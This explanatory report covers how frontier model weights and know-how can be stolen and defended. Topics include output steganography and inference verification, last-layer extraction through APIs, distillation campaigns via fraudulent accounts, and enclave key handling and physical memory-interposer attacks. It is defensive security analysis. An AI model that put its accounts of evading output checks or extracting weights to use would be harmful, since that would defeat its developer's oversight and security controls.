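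Greenblatt imagined a future model of 100 terabytes that writes a short book of 100,000 tokens for each of 8 billion people. If the developer could compress the text to 0.1 bits per token, the books would take up about 10 terabytes, a tenth of the size of the model. This looks optimistic given the known sizes of recent models, since the same books would take up more than six times as much space as the published version of Kimi K3.

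To compress the text this much, the developer would keep the strong model in an inner data centre and send its answers through an outer one. Both would have a copy of a weaker model that the developer could accept losing. The weaker model would predict each token of the answer, and the inner data centre would send only the information needed to correct those predictions. The outer data centre would use its copy to rebuild the full text and send it to the customer. In a small experiment for the essay, Fabien Roger got below 1 bit per token. Greenblatt thought reaching 0.1 bits per token would probably take further measures, such as training the strong model to write more predictably.

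The developer could also keep a lot of data inside, including customers' questions, rejected drafts and most of a model's intermediate reasoning. Its own researchers could work on computers beside the inference servers, with a separate limit on what leaves those computers.

Greenblatt gave about a 25 percent chance that such a scheme could cheaply stop all theft of the weights short of a physical break-in at the data centre, and about a 60 percent chance that serious work on compressing and limiting uploads would at least be a useful line of defence. Greenblatt acknowledged not being a security expert, and the estimates depend on how much text the companies generate, which outsiders can only guess.

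Rinberg has since made a rough estimate with more recent figures, assuming that OpenAI produces about 1 terabyte of text a day and that a frontier model also takes up about 1 terabyte. An upload limit on its own would then delay a thief by only about a day. A reader of the post estimated 1 to 10 terabytes for both a data centre's daily output and the size of a model, and Rinberg largely agreed. If both figures were near the same end of that range, the theft would still take around a day.

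The developer could gain more time by compressing its answers. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues tested several ways to do this in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026). Using a language model to predict the text cut real chatbot conversations to 18 percent of their original size without changing a word. Adjusting the model slightly for different subjects, such as medicine or mathematics, cut them to 9 percent. Rinberg estimates that the first method would extend the one day to about five days, and the second to about ten.

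They compressed the text further by allowing the wording to change. When they asked the model to rewrite its answers to mathematics and coding problems as briefly as possible, the compressed text took up between 3 and 4 percent of the original. Rinberg puts the delay at 20 days, although these ratios would give 25 to 30.

A more extreme method sends only ten bits per problem. A small model attempts a problem and then generates ten yes-or-no questions about its attempt for the large model to answer. The large model can work out the questions itself, so only the ten answers have to leave the protected servers. On easier tests, the small model then solved 23 to 72 percent of the problems that only the large model had solved before. On harder tests, it solved 7 to 38 percent.

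Much of the improvement seems to have come from the small model checking its own work. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it solved 23 percent with the large model's help and 19 percent when it answered its own questions. On AIME, a mathematics competition for strong students, it did slightly better without help. Rinberg says the method isn't ready for real use.

Thieves can use compression too. A 1-terabyte model with 8-bit parameters would shrink about sevenfold at 1.15 bits per parameter, if the results for small models apply to large ones. That would reduce the ten days to about a day and a half.

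All these estimates assume that the thief takes over the whole outgoing connection. But as another reader pointed out, customers would notice if OpenAI's service stopped answering for a day. A thief who could use only a tenth of the connection would need ten times as long. However, the developer has to set the limit somewhat above normal use to allow for busy periods, which leaves some spare capacity for the thief to use.

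At least one leading developer, Anthropic, already uses upload limits. It announced "preliminary" ones in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. They restrict how fast data can leave the secure systems that hold the weights, and the company can block traffic that uses an unusual amount of bandwidth. Anthropic said it expected the limits to become low enough "over time" to make it very difficult to take the weights before someone noticed, which implies they weren't yet that low.

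Anthropic also found that setting the limits forced it to work out what data was leaving its systems and why, which helped it detect other problems. In its full report on the new security measures, it called the limits "experimental" and said they could prepare it for keeping weights on networks with no outside connection, if that becomes necessary. The measures as a whole targeted criminals, industrial spies and ordinary insiders, but not state attackers who single out the company.

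An upload limit doesn't stop an attacker who controls the servers from running the model there without safeguards. Greenblatt considered this less serious than losing the weights, since the developer can still discover it and shut it down. People could also carry the weights out on a storage device, so the developer has to search staff and guard the building as well.

### Changing the weights

Brown and colleagues also tested three defences that alter the weights. One makes the weights harder to compress. Compression exploits patterns in the weights, so the researchers trained a small Qwen model further with a penalty for similarities between rows of weights. The gain was only 3 to 10 percent and varied a lot. In the text-only example, it would add 6 to 19 days to the original 188 days.

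In 2023, Buck Shlegeris, also of Redwood Research, proposed a more ambitious defense in which the developer regularly changes the weights without changing the model's answers. This is possible because many different sets of weights can perform the same calculation. For example, if one layer doubles a value and the next halves it, the result doesn't change. A thief who copies the weights piece by piece over several months would end up with pieces that don't fit together.

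The thief can undo much of this. Shlegeris had already realised that a standard mathematical procedure can convert the changed pieces back into a common form. Brown and colleagues tried this on one layer and got it working again with only tens of steps of further training. Recovering every layer at once was much harder, so they didn't show that a thief could rebuild a whole model with little compute. Adding random noise made the thief's reconstruction almost 50 percent less accurate, but it also lowered the model's MMLU score by 6 percent, and they think a skilled attacker could filter out the noise. They conclude that the defence isn't enough on its own.

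The researchers were most hopeful about forensic watermarks, which help trace theft but don't prevent it. The developer makes tiny changes to selected weights in each copy of the model to record when and where it made that copy, for example on which server. If the weights later turn up elsewhere, the developer can read the mark to find out which copy leaked.

Adding the mark to one layer took a tenth of a second on a single AI chip. After further training on 1.2 million tokens, fewer than 3 percent of the mark's bits were wrong, and an error-correcting code recovered the whole message. Brown and colleagues didn't test the mark against someone deliberately trying to remove it. They also report no test against the extreme compression they expect thieves to use, which could matter more because a thief might destroy the mark without knowing about it.

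A developer has to get hold of the stolen weights to read a watermark in them. A watermark could therefore help in a case like Mistral's, where someone posted the files publicly, but it would help much less against a government that runs a stolen model in secret.

### Checking answers against a trusted copy

Defenders can also slow a thief by looking for hidden data in the model's answers. Simple filters can search for long strings of numbers, or for text that a language model finds unusually hard to predict. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues consider these filters useful as a first line of defence that takes few resources, but too easy for a capable attacker to evade. They propose checking whether the model would have written the answer the server sent.

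This is possible because a language model's randomness is repeatable. The model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the server chooses among them using random numbers generated from a starting value called the seed. Anyone with the same model, question, settings and seed should get almost exactly the same answer. An attacker who hides data in an answer has to make it differ somewhere from the expected one.

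The check has four steps:

1. The server that handles customers' requests logs every question and answer, along with the seed and the versions of the model and its code.
2. A separate verification server picks a random sample from the log and runs it through a trusted copy of the model.
3. The verification server gives each token a score for how likely an honest server would have been to choose it.
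4. It flags tokens with very low scores, and the security team investigates if they form a suspicious pattern.

The verification server processes the question and the logged answer together and computes which token it would have generated at each point. It doesn't generate a new answer, because a single different word would change everything after it. Processing the logged answer also takes much less chip time than generating a new one, since models typically use their chips three to five times less efficiently when generating text than when processing existing text.

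Even an uncompromised server doesn't always give the same answer to the same question. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of the calculations can slightly affect the result, and that order can vary with how busy the server is. These differences occasionally change which token the server picks. The researchers sent one question to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times with the same seed. At about 95 percent of the points in the answers, only one token ever came next, and most of the other points had two possible tokens. When they ran a Llama model on their own computers, only one token came next at 99.8 percent of the points.

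The score therefore has to allow for harmless differences, so it estimates how likely a small rounding error would be to produce the token in the log. For one model, about 0.1 percent of correctly chosen tokens still got the worst possible score, so the researchers added a second test based on how highly the model ranked the token before the random choice. A token with a good score counts as safe. A token with a poor score counts as suspicious if it was among the model's top choices (the top eight, for example) and as dangerous if it wasn't.

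They used these categories to calculate the most an attacker could hide by any method. Where the check would accept only one token, the attacker has no choice and can't hide anything. Where it would accept two, the attacker can hide at most one bit, and in general the limit is log₂ of the number of acceptable tokens. A suspicious token from the top eight can carry at most three bits. The limit for a whole answer is the sum of the limits for its tokens.

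Rinberg and colleagues tested the check on four open-weight models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters, using 500 questions from real chatbot conversations. With the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, an attacker could use less than 0.5 percent of the text's capacity to carry hidden data, so a theft would take more than 200 times as long as it would at full capacity. The check worked slightly less well with longer inputs of 4,000 to 12,000 tokens.

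The paper uses the wrong unit in one of its examples. It says that the time needed to steal a 1-terabyte model would rise from about one day to more than 200 if the service sends "1000Gb" a day. Gb normally means gigabits, and at 1,000 gigabits a day the original theft would take eight days. The figures only work if Gb here means gigabytes.

The other mistake is in the rate of false alarms, meaning honest tokens that the check marks as dangerous. The abstract gives a rate below 10⁻², or 1 percent, but the list of contributions gives 10⁻² percent, which is 100 times lower. The lower figure seems more likely, because the paper's charts show the rate in percent. For answers of 500 tokens, a rate of 1 percent would mean five false alarms per answer on average, while 0.01 percent would mean one in every 20 answers.

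The 200-fold delay also doesn't apply directly to the times in Brown and colleagues' example, because their attacker could use only a tenth of the output to begin with. That attacker hides about 4.8 bits per word. If a token can carry at most 16 bits, as Rinberg and colleagues assume, then 0.5 percent of that is 0.08 bits per token, or about 0.11 bits per word. The theft would then take about 45 times as long, or roughly 23 years instead of 188 days, which would still make it pointless for almost any model.

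The developer can check a random sample of answers instead of all of them. If 1 percent of answers contain hidden data, a sample of 460 has a 99 percent chance of including at least one of them. A sample of 12,460 has the same chance of including at least 100, which would give the security team much stronger evidence. A thief who hides data in a smaller share of answers is harder to catch but takes longer to get the weights out.

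If the check runs only after answers have gone out, it can't stop the data in them from leaving. The developer could hold answers back until they pass, or slow down users and servers that produce a lot of suspicious tokens. It could also isolate a server and look for signs of tampering.

All of this depends on several parts of the system that the attacker must not control:

- The verification server has to run the correct code and must not leak the weights itself.
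- The log has to include every answer exactly as it left the building, and nobody may change it later.
- The attacker must not be able to predict or influence which answers the verification server will check.
- The attacker must not be able to choose the seed, since someone who controls the randomness can send a message through it.

The paper's main description of the threat allows outside attackers to choose the seed, but an appendix requires that no attacker can choose or influence it. Developers that want the full protection should follow the paper's advice not to let users set seeds.

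An attacker who can take over the inference servers may well try to take over the verification server too. Rinberg and colleagues argue that the verification server is easier to defend, because it can run slower, simpler code and needs to send out little besides its verdicts. A developer could keep it almost entirely disconnected from other systems, or have several teams run separate verification servers.

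The researchers tested ordinary questions, but an attacker might find unusual ones for which the model has many equally plausible answers. They also didn't test speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts text and a large one checks it. Depending on how a developer uses it, speculative decoding could leave more room for hidden data.

The check covers only data in the model's answers. It can't detect a thief who sends signals through the timing of the answers, a thief who only needs the key to an encrypted backup, or an employee who copies the weights from a development computer. It also doesn't help against distillation, because distillation uses answers that are exactly what the model should have written.

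## Copying a model's abilities without taking its weights

A rival can get much of what it wants from an AI developer without breaking into the servers that hold the weights. With an ordinary API account, it can calculate some of the weights from the model's answers, or train its own model to imitate those answers. It can also learn how the developer built the model and copy its methods. Upload limits do little to stop this, because the rival needs only a small amount of data or the answers the developer already sells.

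### Calculating weights from a model's answers

Researchers could already work out the exact weights of some small neural networks from their outputs, but these methods failed on language models, which are far larger and have components the methods couldn't handle. The methods also needed to make tiny changes to the input, and language models accept only whole tokens. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, found a way to recover one layer of models that OpenAI was selling.

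They recovered the last layer, which turns the model's internal calculations into a choice of words. The earlier layers boil the text down to a list of h numbers. The last layer multiplies this list by a table of weights, W, to give a score for each of the l tokens in the model's vocabulary:

scores = W × (list of h numbers)

The model then converts the scores into probabilities. The vocabulary size, l, is much larger than the length of the list, h. In the largest LLaMA model, for example, l is 32,000 and h is 8,192.

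All 32,000 scores therefore depend on only 8,192 numbers. Once an attacker has the scores for about h different questions, the scores for any new question are a weighted sum of the earlier ones. The attacker can find h by counting how many sets of scores are independent. Singular value decomposition, a standard procedure, then gives W in a scrambled form, because many different versions of W could produce the same scores.

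Carlini and colleagues first tried this on six open-weight models whose sizes they knew. For five of them, their estimate of h was within one of the true value. For the smallest version of GPT-2, they got 757 instead of 768, and found that the model effectively used only 757 of its dimensions.

Commercial APIs don't reveal every token's score, but some gave the probabilities of the most likely tokens and let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen ones. The researchers combined these features to reconstruct the remaining scores. With OpenAI's permission, they recovered the whole last layer of two of its older models, ada and babbage, for under $20. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, they recovered only its hidden dimension, h, for under $200, and estimated that recovering the whole layer would cost under $2,000. They told the affected companies and deleted the data they had taken from OpenAI's models.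 OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive.

In the largest LLaMA, the last layer has 8,192 × 32,000 = 262 million weights, or 0.4 percent of the total, and is useless without the rest. Knowing the hidden dimension h still helps a rival guess how large the whole model is. The experts RAND interviewed had disagreed about whether extracting weights this way was very easy or obviously infeasible. Extracting the last layer of these models was cheap, but Carlini and colleagues left open whether future attacks could recover more.

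### Training a model on another model's answers

Researchers call the model that a rival trains by distillation the student, and the stronger model it imitates the teacher. A typical training loop has five steps:

1. The rival collects questions on a subject that the student handles badly, such as fixing software.
2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers.
3. It throws out bad answers, such as code that doesn't run.
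4. It fine-tunes the student to make each saved answer more probable, token by token.
5. It tests the student and collects more questions on whatever it still gets wrong.

The rival can also use the teacher for reinforcement learning, in which the student practises tasks and gets a reward for good results. The teacher can write the tasks or grade the student's attempts.

Answers are much more useful for training if they include the teacher's reasoning. The student can learn very little from a single number given as the answer to a difficult mathematics problem, but from two pages of working it can learn how to choose a method, break the problem into parts and check for mistakes. The Jamestown Foundation, a US research institute, reviewed Chinese papers on distillation from 2024 to 2026 and described this step-by-step reasoning as the most expensive ability to build and the one in which US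 developers have the clearest lead.

Developers therefore often hide a model's full reasoning from customers. In October 2026, researchers at Xint reported a flaw in OpenAI's "compaction" process, which condenses long conversations so a model can continue them. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the flaw let the researchers move reasoning from one model to another, which could make distillation cheaper. The finding shows that hidden reasoning can leak through a feature built for another purpose, but it does not show that a rival used the flaw.

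### The campaigns against Claude

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) is the most detailed public account of distillation by rivals. It accuses three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of nearly 700 per account.

| Developer | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
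| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, understanding images |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, use of tools |

DeepSeek's campaign was by far the smallest, but some of its requests were well suited to training. It asked Claude to write the reasoning that could have led to a finished answer. This reasoning may differ from how Claude reached the answer, but a student model can still learn from it. DeepSeek also had Claude rewrite questions about topics such as dissidents and party leaders so they would pass censorship. Anthropic thought this was probably meant to teach DeepSeek's own models to steer away from those topics.

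Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

A single request of this kind can look like ordinary work. Anthropic's example is a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which becomes suspicious only when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed these requests with those of unrelated customers.

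Anthropic said it had linked each campaign to a company "with high confidence", using internet addresses, payment patterns and other account data. It traced some accounts to individual researchers at DeepSeek and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It didn't publish the underlying records, so outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic also has a stake, because it supports US limits on chip exports to China. It argues that distillation makes those limits look less effective than they are.

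Other developers reported similar activity that month. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect its models' answers, and Google described attempts to extract abilities from Gemini.

### The agencies' warning and China's reply

On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI made the accusations official in a joint cybersecurity advisory, which added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies that Anthropic had named. The agencies say that the six firms have extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, and that distillation is the core of how they develop models. They name Claude Fable 5 as a source for Moonshot's Kimi K3 and GPT-4o as a source for Kimi K2.

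The agencies also say the Chinese government was "likely" aware. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that they infer this, without direct evidence that the state directed or coordinated the campaigns.

Some details in the agencies' lists are inconsistent. They list 12 models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. The 12 include GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in late September, but DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. DeepSeek may have used the two newer models to train later ones, but they can't have contributed to the original V3 and R1. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published for anyone to use. These problems are a reason not to rely on the lists for which models were used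 to train which others, though they don't disprove that the campaigns took place.

None of the six companies responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. The next day, China's Ministry of Commerce said they were groundless and had no legal basis, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) in the state-run Global Times. The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies. In July, Beijing had already accused US firms of training on Chinese models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese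 Examples* (2026).

The agencies recommend that AI companies watch for suspicious accounts, such as new ones that immediately reach their maximum usage, and share what they find with each other. Their most disputed advice is to make answers subtly less useful for suspected distillers without telling them. A distiller who knew about the change could switch accounts. But The Next Web objects that the companies would be acting on suspicion alone, and that any ordinary customer they wrongly suspected would get worse answers without knowing it. A research team running a large test, for instance, can look a lot like a distiller.

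### How much a student learns

According to DeepSeek's January 2025 technical report on R1, the company used R1 to prepare about 800,000 training examples, many with full reasoning, and fine-tuned an Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters on them. The fine-tuned model solved 72.6 percent of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 79.8 percent for R1, which has about 20 times as many parameters. When DeepSeek instead trained the same Alibaba model with reinforcement learning, the model solved only 47 percent.

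Distillation can therefore transfer most of a teacher's skill at a particular kind of task, using less computing power than the student would need to learn it alone. But conditions here were unusually good, because DeepSeek owned the teacher and could see all its reasoning, and the student had already learned a great deal from Alibaba's pre-training. A company that distils a rival's model usually sees only what the API returns.

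Distilled answers are far too few to replace that pre-training, so a company has to build a good model of its own before it can benefit much from someone else's answers. If each of the 16 million exchanges with Claude contained 1,000 tokens, the three companies together would have collected 16 billion tokens. By Brown and colleagues' figures, even Alibaba's small Qwen2-1.5B trained on about 10 trillion, more than 600 times as many.

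It is much harder to say how much distillation improved the Chinese models. In July 2026, the White House accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5 to make Kimi K3, according to CyberScoop. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that researchers replied that there was no evidence for this, and that some pointed to technical innovations in K3. Those replies came before the agencies' advisory, but they still have some merit, because evidence that Moonshot collected Claude's answers doesn't show how much the answers improved K3. To measure that, someone would have to train K3 with and without them, and only Moonshot can do so.

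US agencies say that distillation greatly shortens development and cuts its cost. But in an April memo, the White House official Michael Kratsios called distilled abilities "fragile foundations", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). He argued that companies relying on them should have little confidence in their models as defences improve. Both claims could be true if a student model does well on tasks like those it trained on but worse on unfamiliar ones, or if its maker can't keep up after losing access to the teacher model.

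### Whether distillation is theft

Lichtenberg (2026), writing in Fortune, described a long-running debate over the line between fraud and normal industry practice. People who call distillation theft can point to the fake accounts, the evasion of regional bans and the attempts to extract reasoning that the developer had hidden. A rival that distills a model also saves money because someone else paid for the research.

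On the other hand, the developer still has its model, and it offered the answers for sale. Using them to train a competing model breaks its terms of use, but breaking a contract isn't normally theft. US developers are also in a weak position to complain about others learning from their work without permission. CyberScoop notes that artists, authors and media companies are suing them over the material they trained on.

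"Fraud" is a better word for the campaigns that Anthropic describes, because it covers the false identities without implying that anyone owns an ability. It wouldn't cover a company that openly bought access and then trained on the model's answers. Both could do the same damage to the developer, so choosing a word doesn't settle what the law should allow.

### Stolen know-how

A competitor that learns how a developer trains its models can apply the same methods to its own. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study published in July 2026 (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues), examines how to protect this knowledge. It defines "algorithmic insights" as new techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper, including ways to design and train a model, improve it after pre-training, or run it more efficiently.

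Such insights can save a lot of compute. For language models from 2012 to 2023, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer whose methods were two years ahead of its rivals' would need about an eighth as much compute for the same result.

An insight can also be small enough for an employee to remember. A 1,000-word description of a training method takes up about 6 kilobytes, less than a hundred-millionth of the size of a 1-terabyte model. Experts at RAND's workshop thought that even an idea as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Large, complicated training systems are harder to steal, but RAND found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to protect.

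RAND's list of 44 attack methods mostly repeats its earlier list of ways to steal weights, but adds six. Attackers can draw information out of employees in conversation, approach former employees, watch or listen from outside the building, do the same from inside it, read a screen over someone's shoulder, or tamper with training data so that a model later reveals secrets. The 20 experts who took part were most worried about people, including staff who accidentally give something away at a conference or social event.

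RAND proposes five security levels for insights, matched to the five grades of attacker described earlier. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Basic security, with monitoring of important computers |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it, exit procedures for departing staff |
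| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Formal separation between projects, no personal devices for AI research, monitoring for unusual behaviour by staff |
| 4 | Most state operations | Networks with no outside connection, soundproof and radio-shielded rooms, strict travel rules |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | No remote work on protected insights, government-style vetting, living quarters on site |

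The main principle is compartmentalisation, dividing knowledge so that no single employee has all of it. This limits what one spy can steal, but it also hinders research, since good ideas often come from combining work in different areas. Levels 1 and 2 cost little, while levels 4 and 5 would change how the whole company works. The experts mostly agreed that the strictest measures have both benefits and drawbacks, but disagreed about whether the benefits were worth it. Those with intelligence backgrounds considered advanced physical security essential against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that it was necessary or cost-effective.

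Stolen know-how is only useful to someone with the compute, data and engineers to apply it. DeepSeek had all three. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that its V3 and R1 models rivalled leading American ones on several tests with about a tenth of the compute and budget. They attribute this partly to better methods, among which they count distillation. DeepSeek's often-quoted training cost of $5.6 million covers only the final run, as the company stated in its report. The US agencies call the figure misleading because it also leaves out the cost of distilled data. Analysts estimate that the company has spent well over $500 million on hardware.

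### What stolen weights are worth by comparison

| What the thief has | What the thief can do with it | What else the thief needs | How long it stays useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last layer | Estimate the model's size | Almost all the other weights | Until the developer replaces the model |
| Distilled answers | Improve another model at selected tasks | A good model and the chips to train it | Until free models are as good at those tasks |
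| Know-how | Train better models | Compute, data and skilled engineers | Possibly several generations of models, unless others discover it |
| The full weights | Run the model without its safeguards | Chips for inference | Until a free model is as good |

A thief gets the whole model immediately only by taking the full weights. In a short, informal blog post, *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee gives several reasons to think the weights are worth less than people suppose. A thief would struggle to make money by selling access, because established companies have more chips and can run models more cheaply. The weights reveal the model's architecture but little else about how the developer made it. Another government might pay $100 million or more for them, but probably not if an open-weight model were only a couple of months behind.

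The chips matter less if the thief only wants to use the model privately, since about 20 would hold the compressed version of Kimi K3. Serving millions of customers, or running thousands of agents at once, would take far more chips.

Time is a bigger problem for the thief. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones. Suppose the gap is nine months and the thief needs 188 days to smuggle out the compressed weights, as in the text-only example above. If the theft starts on the day the model is released, the thief will have the complete weights for only about three months before an open-weight model catches up. A distiller, by contrast, can use each batch of answers as soon as it arrives.

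Banerjee replies that a thief might steal an unreleased model. Open-weight developers can't distil such a model, and its owner may keep it private for months, so the thief could have a longer lead. If the model also speeds up AI research, the thief could use it to build better models. Banerjee imagines a country that has fallen behind catching up by stealing a future model that makes its owner's research five times as fast. To get the full benefit, the thief would need enough chips to run many copies and test their ideas, so this worry applies mainly to states and large companies.

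Stolen weights are also more dangerous than distilled answers. A distiller gets only the answers that the developer's safeguards let through, so may learn little about, say, making biological weapons. Anthropic warns that distilled models are unlikely to keep those safeguards, but a thief who removes them from the original model can use all its abilities.

Losing a model's weights harms a developer most if it happens before release. The weights are also easiest to guard then, because the model has no customers yet, so the developer can set a much lower upload limit.

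## Keeping weights encrypted while the model runs

A developer can encrypt its weights on disk and when sending them over a network, so a thief who copies the encrypted file still needs the key. But an inference server has to decrypt the weights before it can answer a question. In all the smuggling schemes described earlier, the attacker controls such a server and reads the weights from its memory.

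Computers can calculate with data that stays encrypted, but the methods aren't yet practical for AI inference, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) by Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic. Chip makers instead offer confidential computing, in which the machine decrypts the weights only inside a protected area, or enclave, that its own operating system can't read.

### How the enclave gets the key

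The design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe works roughly like this:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and puts the file in ordinary storage. A separate key server holds the key.
2. The inference server starts an enclave and loads a small program into it. The hardware calculates a fingerprint of the program, which changes if anyone alters the code.
3. The enclave creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private. The hardware signs a report containing the fingerprint and the public key. This is attestation.
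4. The key server checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with those of approved programs.
5. If everything matches, the key server encrypts the weights' key so that only that enclave can open it, and sends it over.
6. The enclave decrypts the weights and runs the model.

The key server relies on the GPU's signature, so nothing else can be allowed to produce it. In Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, the private signing key is fused into the chip during manufacturing and no software can read it, according to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*. The key server usually checks the signature only at startup.

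GPUs are separate from a server's main processor, so the protection has to cover the GPU, the main processor and the connection between them. If a GPU has no such protection, a developer can attach it to an enclave on the main processor, but the weights then cross the connection unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this setup isn't fully secure.

Anthropic outlined its own plans in *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*. Only a small program called the loader would handle decrypted weights, and the rest of the inference software, which changes often, would run outside it. The loader would accept only code that several engineers had reviewed. Confidential computing is meant to remove the need to trust computing providers, but some AI chips lacked full support for it, so Anthropic would still rely on its providers to guard the buildings and the software that divides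 each machine among its users. Anthropic called the work early research.

The hardware has improved since then. Nvidia now supports confidential computing on three generations of chips, and its Vera Rubin NVL72 system protects 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs as a single unit. Even one server with eight of the older B300 GPUs has about 2.3 terabytes of GPU memory, enough to hold the published version of Kimi K3. In October 2026, Nvidia added a confidential computing option for developers that run models on other companies' dedicated servers, according to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026).

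### Who can still get at the weights

If a crime syndicate took over the operating system of an ordinary inference server, it could copy the weights from memory. With working confidential computing, it would find only encrypted data there. It couldn't use debugging tools to look inside the enclave, and if it replaced the loader with a version that leaked the weights, the loader's fingerprint would change and the key server would not release the key. The same protections work against a cloud company's administrators and other customers on the machine.

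Cohere's *Security Model*, which describes the Canadian AI developer's confidential service, says that whoever operates the machine can still stop it and that outsiders may still see the size and timing of messages.

A flaw in the loader is more serious, because an attacker who exploits it is already inside the protected area. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend keeping the loader small and using as little outside code as possible. The developer also has to protect the computers that build it. If someone adds malicious code before the developer approves the fingerprint, the key server will accept the malicious version. Several parties can guard against this by building the loader separately from the same source code and checking that the results are identical. When the developer discovers a flaw, it has to remove the old version from the approved list, or an attacker could start that version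 and get the key.

Authorised insiders are harder to deal with, because someone has to decide which programs may receive the key. If the key server is part of the developer's cloud account, a thief who steals an administrator's login may be able to change which programs receive the key and decrypt the weights without attacking an enclave. A developer can run its own key server, but must then secure it. The developer can also put the key server inside an enclave, so that the key never leaves protected hardware. RAND effectively requires the use of an enclave for the key server when models need to withstand state attackers. For especially dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key server offline except when an enclave needs to load the weights.

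Confidential computing doesn't protect forgotten, unencrypted copies of the weights elsewhere in the company, which would be easier targets. It also doesn't prevent distillation, and a compromised enclave could still hide weights in its answers, which inference verification is meant to detect.

### How much it slows the model down

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared runs on the same server with confidential computing on and off. NVIDIA did its own tests, and *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) measured a wider range of tasks.

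| Who tested | GPU | Task | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Inference with well-configured software | About 1–3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Inference with standard software | 30–40% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |
| NVIDIA | B300 | Inference at 14 settings | 1–7.5% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | Inference with light traffic | 1.1% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | Inference under heavier load | 13–27% |

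NVIDIA advertises 98 percent of normal performance, but only two of its 14 settings reached that level. The average loss was about 4 percent.

The large differences come mostly from software. Yin and Wang found that the GPU did calculations at 99.8 percent of its normal speed. The delay arose on the encrypted connection to the main processor, where each transfer takes extra time and transfers that normally overlap must wait for one another. Programs that send many small pieces of data therefore slow down most. In one test, changing a single setting recovered 57 percent of the lost speed. A redesigned loading program cut the time to load a 120-billion-parameter model from 287 seconds to 8.4 seconds. Most of these figures come from single runs, so they are better evidence of what causes the slowdown than of its exact size.

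A frontier developer has engineers who can make such changes, so its performance loss during inference should be near the low end. At a 3 percent loss, a company with 100,000 GPUs would need about 3,000 more to do the same work. The extra GPUs would be expensive, but their cost would be small compared with the value of a leading model. None of these tests examined whether the protection works.

Developers may also adopt these enclaves because they can keep customers' questions private. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* gives about a 70 percent chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch services that do this by mid-2027. This privacy has a security drawback, because a developer that can't read its customers' questions has less evidence for detecting distillation or other abuse.

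### Attacks through the memory slot

In 2025, researchers demonstrated three inexpensive attacks that defeat the protection if the attacker has physical access to the server. Each attack used an interposer, a small device that sits between a memory module and the rest of the machine.

Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap, and a team from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM. Their devices cost between $50 and $1,000, according to Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025), and worked on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. KU Leuven said its team's device cost less than 50 euros.

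The TEE.fail attack followed in October and worked on DDR5, the newer type of memory. The equipment cost about $1,000, according to the security blog Unmitigated Risk. The attacker also needs control of the operating system's kernel, the core part that manages the hardware. The attack takes three minutes, according to an account quoted in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025). Someone would still have to get into the building and reach the right server.

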